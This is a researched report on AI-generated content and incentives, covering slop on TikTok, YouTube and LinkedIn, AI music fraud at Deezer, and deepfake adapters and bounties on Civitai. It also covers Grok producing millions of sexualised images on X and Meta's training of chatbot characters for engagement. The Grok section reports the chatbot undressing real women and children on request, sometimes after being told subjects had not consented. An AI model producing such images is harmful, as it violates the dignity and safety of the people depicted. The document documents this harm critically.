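These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18% comes from settings that Zhang and Zhang found with a search program, which looked for cases where some human creators survived and others didn't. Whether AI is good for people overall depends mainly on *β*. As AI content spreads, welfare rises steadily if *β* is low, but rises and then falls if *β* is high. Zhang and Zhang chose their main value of *β* to produce the second pattern and did not measure it in a real market.

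It is also doubtful that AI quality has a fixed ceiling, at least as audiences perceive quality. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement from the music streaming service Deezer, cites a 2025 survey that included a blind test, in which 97% of the people who took it couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song. If AI can pass for skilled human work, the gap in the market would be at a higher level of quality, and fewer creators could reach it by improving their work.

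### How much AI content do people see?

In June 2025, researchers at AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, and examined the top 30 results by hand. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 such posts.

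More than 80% of the AI content in TikTok's results came from accounts that specialise in producing and posting it automatically. AI agents can now research trends, make the images, and write and schedule the posts from a single instruction, so one person can make many attempts at a popular post. About half of the AI videos on TikTok were labelled as AI-generated. More than 80% of the AI content looked like real photographs or film.

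Stanusch and colleagues audited search results rather than personal feeds because a feed depends heavily on what its owner has watched before. This makes their results easier to interpret, but the audit covers only a few days and a few subjects, several of them political. They counted anything containing AI imagery, whatever its quality, so not everything they counted was slop.

Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, reported a much higher figure in June 2026. Southern (2026) writes in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to a fresh account were AI slop, about three times the rate on YouTube. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, links the finding to a study of 10,742 TikTok videos. However, *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, describes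 two separate exercises, one covering about 10,000 videos in 20 categories and the other a test with a new profile. The 59% comes from the new-profile test, so it isn't based on the 10,742 videos.

About a fifth of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed a new account were slop. Kapwing found the most slop in children's cartoons, followed by science and education, health, and history, and much less in categories where a video has to show a person. Platforms know almost nothing about a new user's tastes, so regular users may see a very different mix. The difference between AI Forensics' 25% and Kapwing's 59% isn't evidence that slop is increasing, because AI Forensics counted AI imagery in search results and Kapwing counted slop in a feed.

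Text is harder to classify by eye. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran detection software on 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words published between June 2025 and February 2026. The software put 23% of them in its most heavily AI-generated class. It also put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release in that class, so some of the 23% are probably false positives, but the difference between the two periods is still large.

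Music is the clearest example of a large volume of uploads attracting little listening. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, and on peak days they made up more than half of all deliveries. Yet Wendel puts such tracks at only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect the royalties. If the 85% still applied, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

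This is partly because Deezer keeps tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations, so people mostly have to find them on their own. The share might be higher on a service that recommended them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it an interest in presenting AI music as a serious problem.

The audits of TikTok and YouTube counted items but did not measure what creators earned from them. View counts are an unreliable guide to income because not every account qualifies for payment and some views are fake. Stanusch and colleagues mention YouTube channels that had AI material in every video and whose growth and view figures appeared to have been artificially inflated. Deezer's fraud figures are better evidence of a financial motive, because people don't automate streams to enjoy the music. However, Deezer pays no royalties on the fraudulent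 streams it detects.

### What audiences do and what they say

Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn posts with higher AI scores received slightly more engagement, although one might expect less if people dislike AI content. Their software scored each post from 0 to 1. When a post scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts, it received about 1.5% more reactions and 1.9% more comments.

AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, and both features went with more engagement. Together with eight other features of form, they accounted for 92% of the association between AI writing and total engagement. Length alone explained about 60%, and having fewer links another 34%. Among posts that were similar in all ten features, those with higher AI scores had no clear advantage in reactions and only a small one in comments.

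Another feature was asking outright for engagement, as in a post telling readers to comment "TRUST" if they want to learn how to make money on LinkedIn. Such requests were associated with about 60% more comments. The fifth of authors who relied most on AI put them in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the fifth who relied on it least. This is close to what Immorlica and colleagues mean by gaming, but it is still so rare that requests of all kinds accounted for only about 5% of the overall difference.

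Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time and compared the first and second halves of each author's posting history:

| Author's use of AI | Engagement per post | Words per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | +5.6% | +6.8% | +10.7% |
| Hardly changed | +1.9% | +1.3% | −5.7% |
| Fell | −6.4% | −4.1% | +4.5% |

Authors whose use of AI rose wrote 23% more words in total. They could naturally conclude that AI was helping them, whether or not it was. Wu and colleagues point out that people who care more about going viral may be more likely to use AI. Someone who decided to take LinkedIn seriously might start using a chatbot, post more often and write longer posts all at once. The number of posts also rose among authors who cut back on AI, so AI can't be the only reason people post more.

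Most readers of these posts probably didn't know which ones AI had helped to write. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought less of a message when they believed AI had helped with it, and a study in which labels on AI content reduced engagement on TikTok. These findings suggest that people may react to a post they would have ignored if they had known AI helped write it.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which polled 9,000 people in eight countries, found a similar conflict among music listeners. Eighty per cent wanted clear labels on AI music. Among streaming users, 41% would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, though 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, down five percentage points in a year.

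Many people have fully AI-generated tracks in their music libraries. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one in their playlists. About three-quarters of streaming users thought they had none. The comparison doesn't show that most listeners are wrong, because the figures come from two different groups of people and one track is a small part of a large collection.

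Some AI content can be worth having even if the average opinion of it is low. In Brazil, 61% called AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. Some people enjoy absurd AI videos because they're absurd, and a busy manager with little confidence in written English may welcome help with a LinkedIn post.

### Who bears the cost?

The people who lose money from fake streams include other creators. Many streaming services divide a pool of money according to how often people play each track. Suppose a pool of €1,000 covers 100,000 genuine streams, so that each earns one cent. If somebody adds 10,000 fake streams and nobody notices, the payment falls to about 0.91 cents per stream. The honest musicians lose about €91 between them, although they had no part in the fake streams. Their listeners are unaffected, since they hear the same songs as before.

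Deezer cites an estimate that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. The estimate comes from CISAC, which represents creators' rights societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, with Deezer's participation. It is a forecast by organisations with a stake in the matter and doesn't measure past losses.

Creators who lose no money to fraud can still lose attention. A carpenter who films one careful video a week now competes for places in search results with accounts that post dozens a day. It is unclear how much such creators have lost, because the audits show how many places AI content took but not who would otherwise have had them.

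False or careless content also harms the people who believe it. In July 2026 Jason Koebler investigated the company Rosabella for 404 Media. According to the summary in 404 Media's *AI Slop* coverage, the company used AI content on TikTok Shop to market supplements, including products under recall by the US Food and Drug Administration. The advice for selling health products to a 50-year-old was to "make your avatar 50 years old". A sale counts as a success for the shop and the platform even if the supplements harm the buyer.

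People whose faces or voices creators copy have even less say. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* describes families fighting for the dignity of relatives who appear in AI-generated videos. It also mentions the YouTube star MrBeast, who fears that AI replicas could threaten his livelihood, though he can at least warn his large audience.

Stanusch and colleagues mention AI videos, made as true-crime entertainment, in which murdered children appear to narrate their own deaths. If such a video does well, its creator has an incentive to make another about a different child.

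## What did rewards encourage on a site for sharing image models?

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them. It opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Its creators compete with posts, as creators on TikTok or LinkedIn do, but also with models that can each produce any number of images. Much of the site's data is public, so researchers can count what its users built, downloaded and paid for.

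### How Civitai rewarded its creators

Most of the models on the site are adapters. An adapter, often called a LoRA after the most common technique, is a small add-on file that makes an image model produce a particular person, style or subject. For example, an illustrator might publish one that imitates ink drawings, and anyone could download it. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 231,252 models for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, and 221,304 of them were adapters. Half of all the models were tagged "character" and about a third were tagged "anime".

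A model's page on Civitai shows how many people have downloaded, liked and commented on it. Users can follow the model's creator and leave tips in Buzz, the site's currency. They buy Buzz at 1,000 to the dollar and can also spend it on generating images. Users vote on which models to feature in online image generators. Civitai also had a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities.

In autumn 2023 the site added paid requests called bounties. A user describes what they want, attaches example pictures and offers some Buzz. Other users compete to fulfil the request, and the requester rewards one or more of them. Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty for deepfakes of a private person with no significant public presence online.

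### What users downloaded and tipped

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, asked whether abusive content brought its creators attention. They collected details of 87,042 models and 2.7 million images, which was everything on the site up to mid-December 2023. Civitai labelled models that depicted real people, and models that were "not safe for work" (NSFW), a common term for sexual or graphic material. The averages for each kind of model were:

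| Average per model | Real person | All others | NSFW | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 582 | 1,539 | 3,843 | 1,156 |
| Favourites | 67 | 238 | 569 | 177 |
| Comments | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Tips, in Buzz | 7 | 45 | 70 | 37 |
| Images users made with it | 11 | 28 | 36 | 24 |

NSFW models did better than other models on every measure, with more than three times the downloads and nearly twice the tips. Models of real people did worse on every measure and received 15% of the tips that other models did. One likely reason is that an adapter for a single actress interests only people who want pictures of her, while an adapter for a style works with any subject.

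The average NSFW model earned about seven cents in tips, and the average real-person model earned less than one cent. Creators could make more money elsewhere, since a Civitai profile can link to Patreon and similar sites where fans pay creators directly. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of harmful models on eight model-sharing sites, describes one campaign of 668 models that advertised a custom model-making service, which had completed 914 commissions.

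Creators of abusive models had more followers. Wei and colleagues compared active creators, meaning people who had shared at least three models or images. Those with at least three NSFW or real-person models had a median of 1.5 times as many followers as other active model creators. For images, the ratio was six. Model creators who depicted real people were more prominent than those who made neither NSFW nor real-person models, even though each of their models attracted less interest. Among people who posted images, those who posted explicit material were more prominent, but those who depicted real people without explicit material were not.

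These comparisons don't show that abusive content attracts followers. A person who has posted 500 images needs only three explicit ones to count as an NSFW creator, and is likely to have more followers than someone who has posted five images of any kind. Among active creators, 73% met the NSFW threshold.

The site as a whole became more explicit. Wagner and Cetinic examined the ratings of 40.6 million images and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They appear to count every image above the mildest rating, which on Civitai's scale includes revealing clothing and some violence, so the 80% isn't all pornography. The share may have risen because regular users changed what they made, or because people who wanted landscapes and logos moved to other services.

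### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Wagner and Cetinic instead used Civitai's own label for models of real people and found almost the same number, 33,804 adapters.

Tips for the celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, an average of about 53 cents for each of the 2,804 people who had uploaded at least one. Half of these people had uploaded a single model, while one user had uploaded 975.

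To find out whom such models depict, Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models by hand, all based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of image model. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Among the hundred most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted a woman and one a man. The "celebrities" included people who were barely famous. More than a thousand of the models had tags that referred to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

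These counts don't show how many sexual images people made. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to leave such tags off. Some uses are also harmless, and Wei and colleagues give the example of a satirical picture of a politician. People can also download an adapter and use it on their own computers, where neither Civitai nor researchers can see the results.

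### What people paid others to make

Bounties show more directly what users wanted, because requesters have to describe it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Requesters had already awarded 84% of them.

Ghosh and colleagues classed a bounty as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher, a stricter test than the one Wagner and Cetinic seem to have used. By this test, 43% of bounties were NSFW. Including requests with mild images but explicit wording raised the figure to 48%. The weekly share passed half in September 2024 and kept rising.

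Explicit requests paid only slightly more than others, averaging $6.00 compared with $5.30, and payments varied widely in both groups. The bounties paid out about $27,300 in total over 15 months, though comments on some of them suggest that requesters also paid people privately.

The researchers used a language model to search the bounties for requests involving real people, and one person checked every candidate. For requests with explicit pictures, the model saw only the title and description, so it may have missed some. The checks confirmed 323 deepfake requests, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Only 24 were openly NSFW.

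The most active fifth of the people requesting deepfakes posted 56% of those requests. Other bounties were slightly less concentrated, at 53% for safe-for-work requests and 49% for NSFW ones. A few enthusiasts therefore accounted for much, though not all, of the demand that creators saw.

### Why the people depicted had no vote

Suppose a fan offers 5,000 Buzz, or $5, for an adapter that generates images of an actress. The winner collects the Buzz and publishes the file, and 400 other people download it. Civitai's pages then show an awarded bounty, 400 downloads and perhaps a few dozen likes, while the actress appears only as the adapter's subject. If she learned about it, she could open an account and give it a low rating, but that would be one rating among many.

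About 62% of bounties asked for an adapter, while 30% asked for images. The difference matters because a published adapter, unlike a picture, lets hundreds of strangers make their own pictures of the same woman for free. The requester has no reason to consider what those strangers do, and the adapter's popularity makes its creator look more successful.

Civitai let people ask it to remove their likeness, but this helped only those who knew that a model or bounty existed. Some bounties for real people also carried a notice that said only safe-for-work images were allowed and explained how the person could request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found this notice on 86% of the safe-for-work deepfake bounties but only 58% of the NSFW ones.

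Other users sometimes objected on behalf of the person depicted. When several people questioned the ethics of one request, the requester replied that it was acceptable because the example pictures showed their wife, but the site had no procedure for asking her whether she consented.

Civitai's rules banned showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins and colleagues point out that this applied to the pictures on display, so an adapter could stay up as long as its sample images complied. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) had already observed that Civitai made it easy to create sexual images of people without their consent, although the site's guidelines prohibited them.

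### The 2025 ban and what remained

In April 2025, payment companies forced Civitai to stop creators from making money on content showing real people and to make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes didn't satisfy the card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz with credit cards or start new memberships.

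On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people, whether film stars or private individuals, "regardless of context or rating". It said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment partners. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new regulations in the United States and Europe. Payment companies could stop most of Civitai's income, which the people in the pictures had never been able to affect.

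Uploaders kept access to their files for a short period, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. By July, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds. Civitai had hosted more than 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg, so about a tenth of them reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may be on private computers or smaller sites. Hugging Face's policy prohibits content published without the consent of the people it represents. A year later, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, AI Forensics found that the site was still hosting tools that can make sexual deepfakes.

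Some of the material also stayed on Civitai. The site had banned bounties for real people in August 2024, nine months before the wider ban, yet Ghosh and colleagues still found such bounties when they wrote their paper. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive sexual images returned more than 29,000 models. The terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" and "girl", so many of those models may be unrelated to abuse.

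In the most recent count, which runs to May 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 23,947 models across eight sites openly advertised something the sites' policies prohibit or restrict. The number of new ones on Civitai barely changed after the April 2025 rules, from 451 that month to 446 in May. An archive site that publishes no content policy listed a large batch of models from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the new rules. About 12% of all the models in the study were no longer on their original site but remained available through the archive.

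We can learn little about the ban on real people from these figures. Most of the models counted were for sexual content of any kind, and more than a third copied copyrighted characters. Only 935 depicted real people, far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and finished collecting a year after the ban, so the difference doesn't measure the ban's effect.

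### Did rewards create the demand or reveal it?

Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai's Buzz, voting and leaderboard favoured sensational content, and that the community came to see such content as normal and made more of it. Their data are consistent with this, but they call their study exploratory, and they had no version of the site without rewards for comparison.

Much of the demand seems to have come from elsewhere. Sexual deepfakes existed before the site did, and Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2019 report that found 96% of deepfake content online was pornographic. Bounties can explain only a small part of the supply, because even if each of the 323 deepfake requests had led to a new celebrity model, those models would make up less than 1% of the total.

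The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Civitai prohibited bounties for real people, which suggests that technology mattered more than payment. Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image model that was easier to adapt, that same month, and Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to its release. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters in their sample depicted identifiable people.

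By Civitai's own labels, models of real people made up 15.5% of all models in December 2023 and 14.6% in January 2025, while the site's total nearly tripled. The share should have fallen if creators had simply followed average downloads and tips, which were much lower for these models, and risen if the leaderboard and bounties had drawn many creators to them. The two effects may have cancelled out, or most people who made these models may have wanted them for their own use and shared them afterwards.

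People also built such models where they could not earn Buzz. On Hugging Face, 14.5% of the Flux models that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted identifiable people, compared with 35% on Civitai. Civitai's higher figure might reflect its rewards, but it might equally reflect its looser rules or its focus on images. The researchers also selected models differently on the two sites. The people who saved 5,000 banned models did so after Civitai had stopped rewarding them.

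The rewards may still have done harm. Someone who would never pay $5 for an adapter may download one that another person paid for, so a bounty can increase the number of people making images of the woman the adapter depicts, even if it changes nobody's tastes. Likes and download counts can have a similar effect by helping users find a model that already exists. The leaderboard gave status to people who made celebrity models, even though each model attracted little interest. That might help explain why some users made hundreds, but nobody has measured the leaderboard's effect.

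For about a month in spring 2025, Civitai still allowed models of real people but no longer let creators earn from them and made them harder to find. A fall in new uploads of these models that month would be good evidence that rewards mattered, although some creators may have stopped because they expected a ban. The data in the four main studies of the site end before then, between December 2023 and January 2025. Wang and colleagues cover that month, but their monthly figures combine models of real people with every other kind of prohibited model.

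## What happened when an image generator was built into a social network?

Someone who wanted a sexual picture of a real woman through Civitai had to find or commission an adapter, run it and post the result somewhere else. From late December 2025, X users could ask Grok for such a picture in a public reply. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned X at the time. When people mention its X account in a thread, it replies there.

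### From a new feature to millions of images

People had been asking Grok to undress women for months before xAI merged its image editing tools into X. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that one worker on the image generator often saw such requests from spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI still added the editing tools to X in December, so anyone with an account could have Grok alter a photograph.

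On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Interest rose sharply that day, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, by the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, with a peak of nearly 600,000 a day. Many users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children in real photographs. Musk's posts probably helped to spread the idea, but xAI had released the feature only shortly before, so some of the increase might have happened without them.

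X then limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) to 9 January. The number of images fell sharply. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

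X also said that xAI would block such images in the separate Grok app wherever they were illegal. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the app.

### Everything in one thread

Fontana and colleagues divide the older way of making these images into four steps. A person had to get a suitable tool, find and upload a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool is part of the platform, the photograph is often there already, and Grok publishes each picture as it makes it.

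Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph and a stranger replies, asking Grok to put her in underwear. The picture appears below her post, where her friends and colleagues may see it. Other people can like it or ask for something more extreme, which Grok may also post. The woman has no part in the exchange and can object only once the picture is public.

"Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself. Replies like hers may help the thread spread, because a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like in X's published ranking weights. X may have used different weights in January, so this effect is possible but unmeasured.

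Requesters also no longer needed to find someone willing to make the image, as they did on the anonymous message board 4chan. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 requests for AI-made nude images on 4chan and found a matching response to only 22.6% of them.

It is less clear how much the audience's reactions encouraged people to request sexualised images. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 of Grok's replies on X and found that the median reply was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. Most of these replies answered questions, so images may have drawn more views and reactions. But if sexualised images followed the same pattern, most requesters got no response from the audience, and they may have wanted the picture itself or to humiliate the woman in it. An image displayed 44 times can still do a lot of harm if the viewers include her classmates.

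### Two estimates of how many

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. The table combines details from Conger and colleagues with the Center's sample figures, which appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times |
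|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| All images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January |
| Method | AI-assisted analysis | Two AI models, plus a manual check of some posts |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% |
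| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The Center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled that number up to estimate the total. Because the sample was large, the sampling error is only about 1%. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging the age of the person shown.

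The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. The Center counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual, whether or not it began as a photograph of a real person. The 3 million therefore include altered photographs of real people, images of people who never existed, and pictures that users wanted of themselves, and Musk's bikini picture would count too. The Times used models to detect women and sexual content, which doesn't separate real women from invented ones either.

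The two estimates are closer than they look, because the Times left out men and children and covered two fewer days. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the number of women in the Center's analysis at almost two million.

Even if only one in forty of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, Grok would have published 45,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because a video takes more work to make than a still picture.

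### What continued after the limits

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied what Grok did once both limits were in place. X had refused them access to data, so they used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's latest public replies between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image.

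They looked for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%. The daily share varied but never stayed at zero.

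The Center's 65% and the Delft researchers' 3% can't be compared to measure how much the limits reduced abuse. The Center counted any sexualised image, whereas the Delft researchers required an explicit request and a real person. The Delft researchers have no comparable figures from before the limits and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. Their annotator also rejected 42% of what the software had flagged, which is a reason not to treat AI-assisted counts as exact, though other software applying a looser definition might make fewer mistakes.

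The study's 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked Grok for images. A fifth of these users accounted for 56% of the cases, almost the same concentration as among people requesting deepfakes on Civitai. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. Suspending a few accounts would therefore have removed a noticeable part of the problem, but most of the 839 users appeared only once.

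About 81% of the people depicted presented as women. The researchers' model classified 23% as private individuals, but it assigned the right public role in only 52% of the cases they checked. The researchers suspect the true share of private individuals is higher.

Outside the public threads, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician still accessible on Grok's website in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

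### Was engagement the reason?

On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that a surge of traffic over four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. Some of the traffic must have come from people requesting, viewing or complaining about them, but the post gives no breakdown, and a big news story can also increase traffic. X could compare the activity of users who saw these threads with that of similar users who didn't. Without such figures, we know only that the images and the surge in traffic appeared in the same week.

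The Grok app gained users at the same time. Its average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Big Technology describes a rise from around 500,000 a day in late December to nearly a million in early January. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching the top of the App Store "in one country after another". The scandal gave the app free publicity, and some people may have downloaded it because they could still make the images there after X limited the public account.

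Evidence about motive has to come from inside the company, and the Washington Post spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the newspaper that Musk repeatedly championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings in 2025. It measures how long people spend conversing with Grok. During the same push for popularity, xAI loosened its rules on sexual material. It had once told staff to skip such material when labelling Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but by summer 2025 it had changed that rule. For most of the year, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members.

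These accounts are good evidence that xAI wanted more engagement and accepted sexual content as a way to get it, but they don't show that anyone planned the flood of images of undressed women. Some of the sources were anonymous, and neither Musk nor the companies answered the newspaper's detailed questions.

In March, prosecutors in Paris told the American authorities that the controversy "may have been deliberately orchestrated" to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, according to Petrequin (2026), in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”*. The prosecutors have not made public any proof of this. The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help and accused France of using its courts to interfere with an American business.

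X restricted the feature after about ten days. This counts against the idea that it wanted as much of this activity as possible, although regulators had already contacted the company by then. Critics pointed out that the restriction gave users a reason to subscribe. The Nation (2026) quotes a British activist who called the $8 monthly fee "the monetization of abuse".

Carelessness alone would explain most of these facts. A company that judges a new feature by how much people use it has a reason to release it quickly, regardless of the harm to the women in the photographs. Vergnolle (2026) takes a harsher view in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, arguing that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

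### Who is responsible?

In early January, X put the responsibility on its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Later that month it declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that the company immediately fixes the fault if hostile prompts get past its defences. His denial covers only nudity, so it doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, which also includes children in underwear or swimwear. Afterwards, xAI advertised for more safety staff.

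In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a man in South Carolina of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was itself being sued by plaintiffs who argue that the company is responsible. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on such material and that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails".

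The main European investigations have lasted most of a year. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced that its staff would test Grok on X from their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content. By then Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

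The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January to decide whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The same day, it extended an older investigation into X's recommender systems. According to Vergnolle, the Grok case was still undecided on 3 December. She found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

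In Paris, prosecutors searched X's offices in February and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview in April. Their investigation also covers Holocaust denial by Grok and alleged manipulation of X's algorithms.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, estimated in its stock market filing that legal risks connected with Grok could cost it more than €460 million, according to Clubic. The harm to the women and children in the pictures could be much greater or smaller than that figure suggests, since many of them will never sue and some may not know that the pictures exist.

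## How is a chatbot trained to raise engagement?

Most of what we know about xAI's aims for Grok comes from former employees, but Meta has published its own account of tuning a chatbot for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions, V1 to V15, between early 2024 and spring 2025. It opened the characters to the public in July 2024, soon after V7.

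Engagement depends on what many people do over several days, so a training program cannot directly calculate which change to a model would raise it. The team instead trained a reward model to estimate how engaging each reply was, adjusted the chatbot slightly towards replies that scored higher, tested it on users and then repeated the process.

### One cycle of training

Suppose a user is chatting with a character who is a gruff sea captain, and writes that he has failed his driving test.

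The training cycle starts with conversations between users and Meta's chatbot characters. Software removes those that fail safety and privacy checks, thins out near-duplicates and balances the rest. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample. Because first impressions matter, at least 10% must be opening exchanges.

Annotators then see the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies. In one, the captain tells the user to try again. In the other, he asks what went wrong and admits he once ran a ship aground. The annotators choose the more engaging reply. They also mark stock phrases and refusals of harmless requests, and rewrite poor replies. The team discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, since the reward model might otherwise learn only to score longer replies higher.

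The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln *σ*(*r* of the chosen reply − *r* of the rejected reply)

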